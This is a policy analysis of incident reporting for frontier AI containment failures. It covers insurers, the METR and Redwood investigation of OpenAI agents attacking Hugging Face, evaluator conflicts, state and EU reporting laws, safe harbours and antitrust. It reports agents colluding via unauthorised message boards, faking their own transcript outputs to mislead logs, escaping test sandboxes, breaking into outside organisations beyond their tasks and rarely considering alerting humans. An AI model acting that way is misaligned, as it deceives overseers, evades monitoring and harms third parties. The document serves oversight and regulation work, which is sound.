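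What a report reveals doesn't always hurt the developer that files it. An agent that escapes through a previously unknown flaw has shown that it is capable, which may impress some customers and investors. Developers might therefore be more willing to report a spectacular escape than a network connection left open, although rivals could check their own systems for an open connection much more easily.

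### What insurers could add

Some smaller AI companies already buy insurance to reassure business customers, and their insurers require certain safeguards. But insurers lack good models of the risks from frontier AI, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A registry could supply some of the data those models need.

If insurers could read individual reports, though, they might charge developers that report failures more than those that stay silent. The nuclear insurer NEIL largely avoids this problem by basing a plant's premium on an inspector's grade. An AI insurer could similarly base discounts on whether a developer had working monitors, responded to the registry's alerts and let outsiders check its test environments. The insurer would then need only totals from the registry, rather than individual reports.

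Trout would go further and require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they owned together. He expects little change without such a requirement because the policies now on sale cover only small and medium-sized accidents. Unlike the 1975 nuclear scheme, a jointly owned insurer would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety before anything went wrong.

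Ordinary liability insurers could discourage reporting. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information, since an insurer doesn't have to pay for a loss that nobody can prove. Before filing its first report, a developer would need its insurer's written agreement that reporting would not void its cover.

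## Independent evaluators as investigators, operators and sources of failure

A developer can report only what it noticed, and it may leave out what embarrasses it, so a registry needs outsiders who can check developers' reports. Third-party evaluators are well suited to this because they know how to test agents and often already have access to unreleased models. But evaluators can be involved in incidents themselves. Irregular, for example, is an evaluator that built the environments from which several developers' agents broke into other organisations.

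Evaluators could take on four roles around a registry: testing models, investigating incidents, checking that fixes work and running the registry itself. Some already combine several of these. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (*Updates*). Two months later it published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the same model took part.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

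OpenAI invited METR to investigate and agreed terms with it on 29 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, could examine events between 26 June and 13 July and answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

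*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the researchers' access grew. They had planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI gave them about 200 more before they left, but they still could not draw confident conclusions. On a second visit they took a random sample of messages from the board the agents used to communicate. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the agents that wrote only three of them in their transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

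OpenAI then invited the researchers back a third time and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search. With these, the researchers could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them. They also first learned on this visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, in at least 96 cases, by replacing the real output of a command with text of their choosing. The fakes were small tests, but designers of a registry that relies on logs should take them seriously. Storing the logs out of the agents' reach would not have helped, because the agents changed the output before the system recorded it.

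The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The early explanation was that they wanted the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had decided that their tasks were impossible. They were often right, as ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way.

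The agents had already worked out how to generate the codes that would earn a pass. They did not use them because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could apparently have passed without attacking anyone. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

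Another developer could use these findings without knowing anything secret about OpenAI's models. It could remove impossible tasks from its tests and check whether its package service lets one agent see what another has fetched, which is how the agents first found each other.

### What the investigators could not examine

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so the investigators could not question or rerun it. That was a reasonable security measure, but it ruled out the most direct way of testing why the agents behaved as they did. A registry could ask developers to keep such a model available to investigators under strict controls.

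The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last exclusion soon looked important. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nine days after the investigation's report came out, outside researchers revealed the agents' posts on the German wiki. According to Fortune, unnamed employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. An investigator free to follow up on what OpenAI's researchers said might have found the wiki first.

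The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that model. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. In one case, it described an agent's disguised attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might well have refused to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

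OpenAI had final authority to remove any non-public information from what the investigators published, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators submitted their first draft on 1 August and published on 26 August, after several rounds of comments and redactions.

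They did keep one useful safeguard, a first-page statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A registry could require the same statement from every outside investigator, so that readers would know whether something important was missing, even if they couldn't know what it was.

### What the companies investigated themselves

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, covers much of what the outside evaluators had to leave out, including why safeguards failed and how OpenAI planned to prevent a repeat. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims. The most independent investigators therefore studied the agents, while OpenAI and its advisers judged OpenAI's security.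 In October, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally.

Anthropic was also investigating itself when it studied its four break-ins, but its account shows what investigators can do with full access to a model. Its researchers restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether they still attacked. They also studied the models' internal activity. This work led Anthropic to withdraw much of its July explanation. An outsider with only the transcripts would have found it much harder to show that the explanation was wrong.

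METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic says the agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR's list of publications included no findings by early November, but Anthropic had already discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. This suggests that expecting an outside review can make a company search its own records more carefully.

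### When the evaluator is the cause

Irregular's response is difficult for outsiders to assess. Its spokesperson told Martin in August that no issues remained open, and the company later repeated this while saying that its audit was still under way. It promised a white paper on running such tests safely, including when to allow internet access, but gave no publication date. In The Record, Alan Woodward complained that the company had not said who was responsible for each repair or given criteria others could use to check the results. Irregular's customers may be able to inspect its environments, but a registry could let them all rely on one inspection.

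Anthropic changed what it asks of evaluators. It paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new practices in place. Anthropic now asks testers who use such models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- Block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
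- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment.
- Monitor each run live and stop it if the agent goes out of bounds.

The fourth practice directly addresses the misleading prompts in the Irregular cases, but the third may be more widely useful. Two of the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed began after Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, as did the Trajectory Labs agents that attacked Epoch AI's website. A faulty prompt sometimes made AISI's task look impossible too. AISI's agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed, so solvable tasks would not prevent every incident. But the same problem occurred at four different testers, and a registry that recorded whether each task was solvable could have made that obvious much sooner.

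After the attack on its website, Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for tests like Trajectory's: informed consent, active monitoring and full reporting. Consent is the hardest to apply, because if agents can access the whole internet, nobody knows in advance whose permission they will need. That is a good reason to limit agents to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed. Active monitoring has to include the power to end a run, because Trajectory's agents saw through its attempts to redirect them.

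Anthropic's list of practices omits full reporting. An evaluator could follow every practice on it and still tell only Anthropic if an agent broke into a company. Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts voluntarily.

### Whether an evaluator can warn a second client

An evaluator that works for several developers may be the first to see that they share a problem, but confidentiality can prevent it from telling them. Under the rules described in METR (2026), only the researchers on a project know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by an animal codename. Staff may not comment on a developer using non-public information, and they are warned against confirming that they lack access to a model, since that can reveal who has it. METR also puts developers' internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four classes of data.

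Developers would probably give outside evaluators less access without confidentiality rules. But these rules might prevent a researcher who found an open connection in one developer's tests from telling a colleague working with another developer. The rules might allow exceptions for emergencies, and a registry should require them to.

Irregular told OpenAI about the fault two days after hearing from Anthropic, so it was evidently able to share something. This case was easier than most because the fault was in Irregular's own environment, and it could describe the problem without revealing anything about Anthropic's models. Irregular was more cautious in public.

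Suppose one client's agent finds a way out of a commercial sandbox that a second client also uses. Because the first client's test was confidential, the evaluator may need permission to share the discovery. A standard contract could set the disclosure rules in advance, based on where the fault lies. If the fault is in the evaluator's own environment, the evaluator should warn every client and the registry within a day. If it is in another company's product, the evaluator should tell that company and the registry without naming the client. If it is in the client's own systems, the client should file the report, but the evaluator should be free to file one if the client misses the deadline.

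A single evaluator that demanded these terms might lose work to one that didn't. Evaluators could avoid this by adopting the terms together, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR (2026) says it helped launch. Developers could also agree to accept them as a condition of joining the registry.

### Money, jobs and access

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test. METR is funded mostly by donations. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth during its six days at OpenAI. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges a market rate but never accepts payment that depends on the result. It also keeps staff with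 a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluations.

Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that displeases a developer can still lose its access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The risk is real because, as Platformer points out, OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

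One proposal would deal with both fees and access. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, whose auditing organisation AVERI also refuses cash from frontier developers, has raised the idea of pooled industry funding under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". A developer that could not choose its investigator could not reward a lenient one. The registry could collect the money and assign investigators from an approved list. The list would be short at first because few organisations can analyse thousands of long agent transcripts. The registry would therefore also need to pay for training.

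People also move between developers and evaluators. Brundage used to work at OpenAI. This experience helps an investigator, who has to know where a company keeps its records and which questions its engineers want to avoid. Rules on financial interests cover an investigator who still owns shares in a former employer, but they may not cover one who hopes to work there next year. A registry could bar investigators from joining a company for a fixed period after investigating it.

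An evaluator's past work can also create a conflict of interest. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol only weeks before it investigated agents that ran on it. In March, between the January break-in and those in April, METR had also spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic says that its monitoring efforts had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". METR's review may not have been meant to cover evaluations, but a full investigation of Anthropic should examine why nobody noticed the break-ins, and METR would be a poor judge of whether its own review should have helped.

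### How accident investigators work

Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. They compare this to how plane crashes are investigated, though they accept that the attack was less serious than a crash.

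The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Washington collision, works very differently from METR at OpenAI. It decides what to investigate and can demand evidence. Airlines and manufacturers may supply engineers to help establish the facts, but lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the board writes the analysis itself. The board looks for causes and cannot fine anyone, leaving regulators and courts to decide who should pay or be punished. US law bars using its report as evidence in a suit for damages, though courts can admit the factual records behind it.

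METR could not compel testimony or offer legal protection to people who gave it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, and several attorneys general were interested. They could read anything METR published, which gave OpenAI a legal reason to keep the scope narrow and remove details. An AI investigator would need both the power to compel testimony and the ability to protect it, as the NTSB has. Without protection, engineers compelled to testify would take a lawyer's advice and say as little as possible. The company could still choose which weeks and questions to leave out if the investigator had no power to compel.

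The NTSB also tracks whether others act on its recommendations. It cannot force them to act, and the FAA's record at Reagan airport shows the limits of advice, but a public list of unanswered recommendations is harder to ignore than a private one. A registry could publish such a list for containment failures. METR's report on Hugging Face could not have provided one because OpenAI's planned repairs were outside its scope.

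### Where the registry should sit

The table compares five possible hosts.

| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Existing non-profit evaluator, such as METR | Skilled staff whom developers already trust | Would receive reports about models and tests it had worked on |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Public money, and no power to fine developers | Tests models itself and answers to one government |
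| University centre | Little stake in any test | Researchers want to publish, and projects may depend on short grants |
| Industry body | Members supply both money and reports | Members may shape the rules to suit themselves |
| New non-profit that does no testing | Fewest conflicts | Has to earn trust and find specialists |

AISI has strengths as a potential host, but it would have to number and judge its own failures. It published an account of its incident within a week of discovering it, and as a research body it resembles NASA more than the FAA. The incident happened because AISI gives agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters disabled, and it will presumably have others. It couldn't simply pass those cases to METR, because it is one of METR's donors.

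METR would face the same difficulty with its own tests. Its first scan found no sign that agents had attacked anyone during those tests, but it has had other security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key from an employee's badly protected server and used about $600,000 of free model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because it was not paying for the credits. In May it accidentally exposed a database containing some confidential model output. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes nobody took any of the output. METR published this on 31 August, after showing the post to several AI companies. A registry would be a more attractive target because it would hold every member's unpublished failures.

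Universities have done similar work. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, with government support. But the software company's break with CERT in 2003 shows that being based at a university does not guarantee trust. Developers might trust an industry body with their reports, but Meta or a maker of open models could reasonably doubt a registry that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled.

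Running the registry is the role that most needs to be separate, because an evaluator that ran it would hold confidential reports about its clients, its competitors and itself. An investigator that did not design the repairs is well placed to check them, because it already knows what failed. An organisation that tests models can also investigate incidents, provided it had no part in testing the model or building the environment involved.

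The best host for the registry is probably a new non-profit, or a university centre, that does no testing. Developers could fund it through a compulsory membership fee based on their size, and it could assign each case to METR, AISI or another evaluator with no connection to that case. It would need few staff beyond those who check and number reports. It should agree in advance on an outside investigator for its own security failures, and give that investigator the right to publish without its approval.

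## Reporting laws and government channels

Any registry would have to fit alongside existing government incident reporting. California and the EU require frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such law but began pressing for reports in October 2026. Developers send all these reports to governments, not to rival developers.

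### Who must report what

California's law, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Much of the New York and Illinois laws is modeled on it. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) adds the deadlines.

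| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Who else may see it or act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone may die or be seriously hurt | The legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 |
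| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The attorney general, who can enforce parts of the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously hurt | The public, through anonymised totals from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission, which can fine the company |

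McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the Illinois deadline runs from when a developer learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI finished investigating before it told Australia about the Medicare portal, and a developer could not wait that long under the Illinois rule.

All four laws put the reporting duty on developers, so Irregular, which knew about the fault at several of them, would not have had to report it to anyone. Members of the public may report under the three state laws, and an evaluator could use that route. But California's office must review developers' reports, while it may choose whether to review the public's. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, partly to cover open-weight models. They also argue that an agent's autonomy, tools and setting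 indicate its risk better than the computing power used to train the model.

The content of the reports differs even more than the deadlines. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally, so a company could comply in a paragraph. Signatories of the EU code must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and their response, and later supply a root cause analysis, including the inputs and the safeguards that failed. They must update an unresolved case every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The European report is much closer to a useful registry record, though it has no specific field for the supplier of a test environment.

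### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
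- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI's agents took credentials and code from Hugging Face, but no weights. Nobody died or was hurt, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI had clearly lost control of the agents, but that doesn't meet the reporting threshold without an injury. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI.

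The answer looks arguable only in the deception category. Some agents had faked parts of their transcripts. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for staged deception might not apply. But the fakes that METR and Redwood found were small tests, and officials would have had to conclude that these raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The law is narrow partly because of amendments legislators made in 2025. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, these limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which matters for evaluators' staff.

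New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California but kept essentially the same definition, so their laws would probably not have covered the attack either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. California's first anonymised report, due on 1 January 2027, may therefore include few or none of the year's containment incidents.

### Why the EU is asking questions anyway

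The AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Hugging Face recovered, so it is hard to argue that the disruption was irreversible. The strongest argument is for harm to property, since the agents compromised 41 machines and copied private code, but it is unclear whether that harm was serious enough. The code of practice is much clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the code and found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25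 July.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself required that report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excluded it. The Commission has written that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

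OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but not its agents' posts on the German wiki or an episode in May in which, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks on RubyGems and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that the company may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That reading is probably correct for the wiki posts. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) checks them against the definition of a serious incident and finds that only harm to property is even arguable. OpenAI later said it should have disclosed the wiki episode, so its own standard for disclosure is now broader than the law's.

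The AI Office can investigate without settling any of this, because developers of the most capable models have a separate duty under the Act to assess and limit risks. A company can breach that duty even if it reports every incident on time. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One issue is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

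The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, although news outlets have called this an investigation. Citing a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January and could lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers say the Act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code also commits its signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would naturally include testing. If the exemption does cover tests, though, EU law will not require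 companies to report incidents during testing, the stage at which most of the 2026 incidents occurred.

### The American federal channel

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout. The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments and public pressure. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

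After Anthropic disclosed the police tip and the visa applications on 9 October, the administration's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance, which Hoefer describes as narrower but more detailed. The guidance is voluntary and opens channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

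Under the guidance, a developer should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests only two days after finding that agents had taken over its package service, so a rule against restarting too soon might have helped Hugging Face more than any report.

It is not yet clear how Michael's process will relate to the agencies' channels. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which normally works with the companies that run essential services, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. A developer whose agent broke into a power company might have to report it to Michael's office, the three agencies, several states and the EU, all on different forms. A registry could be useful immediately by offering one form that works for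 all of them.

The Accord's audits could check companies' reporting. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards exist. If the standards required auditors to compare a company's internal incident log with its filed reports, they could find incidents that managers had chosen not to report.

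Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI incidents. Of the main proposals before it, the FRONTIER Act has the clearest channel for reporting them. Its July version combined incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power, and would have overridden state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mainly require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the SAFE exchange, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might hear of incidents without a formal report.

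### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, covers American state laws and the EU's. The table lists the brief's recommendations alongside the current rules and the likely benefit to a registry.

| Recommendation | Present rules | What a registry would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | California's deception category needs no harm; the EU code treats near misses only as background to a serious incident | Attempts that a person or safeguard stopped, as in AISI's test |
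| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | California asks about internal use; lawyers dispute whether EU law reaches tests | Most of the incidents of 2026 |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The EU does not require it; OpenAI invited METR voluntarily | Causes that the developer missed or left out |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | Reports from victims that reach the right company |
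| Specify which data developers must keep | The EU code requires five years for incident documentation, but does not list the transcripts to keep before anyone notices an incident | Evidence for late discoveries, such as Anthropic's January break-in |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | The Commission does not treat a report as an admission; California excuses some honest mistakes | Franker explanations |
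| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | EU signatories must describe their response, but need not share lessons with the industry | Warnings that other developers can use |

Sharing the lessons is the most important change for a registry. Without it, the other six changes would give governments better incident records, but competing developers would keep repeating the same mistakes.

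Laws that require developers to report near misses need the most care, because a regulator that received each one separately could easily overlook the few that mattered. The law could let developers group near misses that share a flaw. Similarly, the EU code already lets a signatory add similar serious incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting deadlines.

GovAI would require an independent investigation only when an incident or near miss was "sufficiently serious". Legislators would have to define that threshold, and California's experience shows that a definition based on injuries can easily exclude an attack on another company. A better trigger would be any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems, even if no one could prove damage.

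### Whether a duty to report makes developers defensive

A legal duty to report incidents eases the free-rider problem of a voluntary registry, because fines discourage developers from withholding reports. It also protects managers who want to report from pressure by colleagues who would rather not.

A company that reports to an authority with the power to fine it will probably let lawyers write the report. They would check whether the incident met the legal definition, file the least the law required and leave out speculation about causes. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting altogether. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

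News reports of the European Commission's inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published long accounts of what went wrong. Google and Meta, whose models also broke into other organisations, disclosed far less. The attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious, and other developers may have received requests too, so the pattern doesn't show that the Commission is punishing candour. But a lawyer at a rival company could reasonably advise the company to publish less about its next incident.

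Explanations are even riskier in American courts. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify a responsible person. A frank report could supply some of the missing evidence, for instance by recording that an engineer saw the agents online and let the test continue. Other developers most need to know about that decision, because alerts are of little use if staff ignore them.

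There is still little evidence that mandatory AI reports turn out defensive, since few companies have filed any and governments have not published them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that reporting should be voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent investigation agency. Wei and Heim also consider how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can be used together. American aviation has long combined mandatory and voluntary reporting, with accidents reported to the NTSB and pilots reporting their own mistakes to NASA.

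### How a safe harbour could join the two

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalties for those that deliberately or negligently misreport. The simplest way to do this for containment incidents would be to split each report into two parts.

| | Notice | Analysis |
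|---|---|---|
| Contents | Dates, systems entered, harm, model, supplier of the environment | Why controls failed, what staff knew, how the model reasoned |
| Recipient | Regulator, victim and registry | Registry and its investigators |
| Deadline | One to three days | About 30 days, with corrections later |
| Legal protection | None | Nobody may use it as evidence for a fine or lawsuit |

Regulators and victims could still get the underlying logs and question the staff, so a company couldn't hide a damaging email by attaching it to its analysis. The company would lose the protection if it filed late, failed to tell the victim, destroyed evidence or lied.

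In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's notice would have listed the 41 machines and the stolen code. Its analysis would have covered the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. The Commission could still have fined OpenAI for poor risk management, but it would have had to prove the case from OpenAI's own records without quoting the analysis.

This promise is deliberately narrow and would protect OpenAI less than it might like. It would remove only the extra risk created by writing an honest explanation. A broader promise that no reported incident would lead to a penalty would let a careless company avoid penalties by filing reports, and would leave organisations such as Hugging Face without a remedy.

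California already forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also lets developers amend incident reports. Such rules would probably have protected Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins, which the company later largely withdrew. California also exempts the reports from public-records requests, although the exemption may not prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy.

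A registry cannot grant the missing protection itself. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 315, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), so that office could promise not to base a penalty on a registry analysis. The promise would not bind a victim who sued under another law, or an attorney general in another state. Reliable nationwide protection for developers would require an act of Congress, and protection in the EU would require separate legislation.

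The three states offer a way to reduce duplicate reports without waiting for Congress. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that opts in then follows the federal rules, and breaking them violates California's law. New York's office may also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk, and BillTrack50 describes a similar provision in Illinois. If Michael's process met the states' standards and named an independent registry as a place to file, one notice could satisfy all three. The voluntary federal standard would also become binding on every developer that opted in.

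GovAI recommends starting with a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how much more developers would disclose under a safe harbour. A government could protect their analyses for two years and ask outside investigators to compare a sample with the companies' logs. If the protected analyses left out as much as the unprotected ones, the government could let the safe harbour lapse.

### Whether regulators may warn other developers

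A government that receives these reports may be the only party that can see the same fault at several companies. California's law lists the bodies that may receive copies, and other developers are not on the list. The yearly report must omit anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and it would come far too late to serve as a warning. The law does not clearly forbid officials from sending a general alert, such as advice to check supplied test environments for open connections. But it does not require them to send one, and they would face more criticism for revealing too much than for staying silent.

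In the EU, developers can make it easier for the AI Office to warn other companies. The code requires signatories to include in their reports any action they recommend the office take. Anthropic, for example, could have recommended that the office alert every company using Irregular's environments, and specified what it could tell them. Under the code's five-day deadline, Anthropic's report on the break-in it found on 23 July would have been due on 28 July, a day before OpenAI heard from Irregular. A report filed that day would have given OpenAI an earlier warning only if the office had forwarded the warning immediately.

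The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body, also wants different channels to support one another. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, stresses getting timely, usable information to "the right sets of actors". When a shared test environment has a fault, those actors include every other developer that uses the environment.

Legislators could remove the uncertainty with a short clause requiring a regulator to pass the technical description of a fault to the registry within a day of receiving it, without naming the developer or victim. The clause would also protect officials who did so in good faith. The registry could then warn developers, evaluators and suppliers, including those that had never joined. Competitors would learn which connection to close even if the developer had reported the incident only to a government,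 because it had to, and kept it from them.

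## Antitrust law and information exchange between rivals

Contact between competing developers carries antitrust risk because a conversation about safety can turn into one about prices or release dates. A registry limited to technical facts would probably be lawful in both the US and the EU, but neither the US Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, has published AI guidance that would reassure a cautious company lawyer.

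### How US law treats an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints and judge them in two main ways, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Agreements to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

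The rule of reason usually has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The companies can then show that it also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

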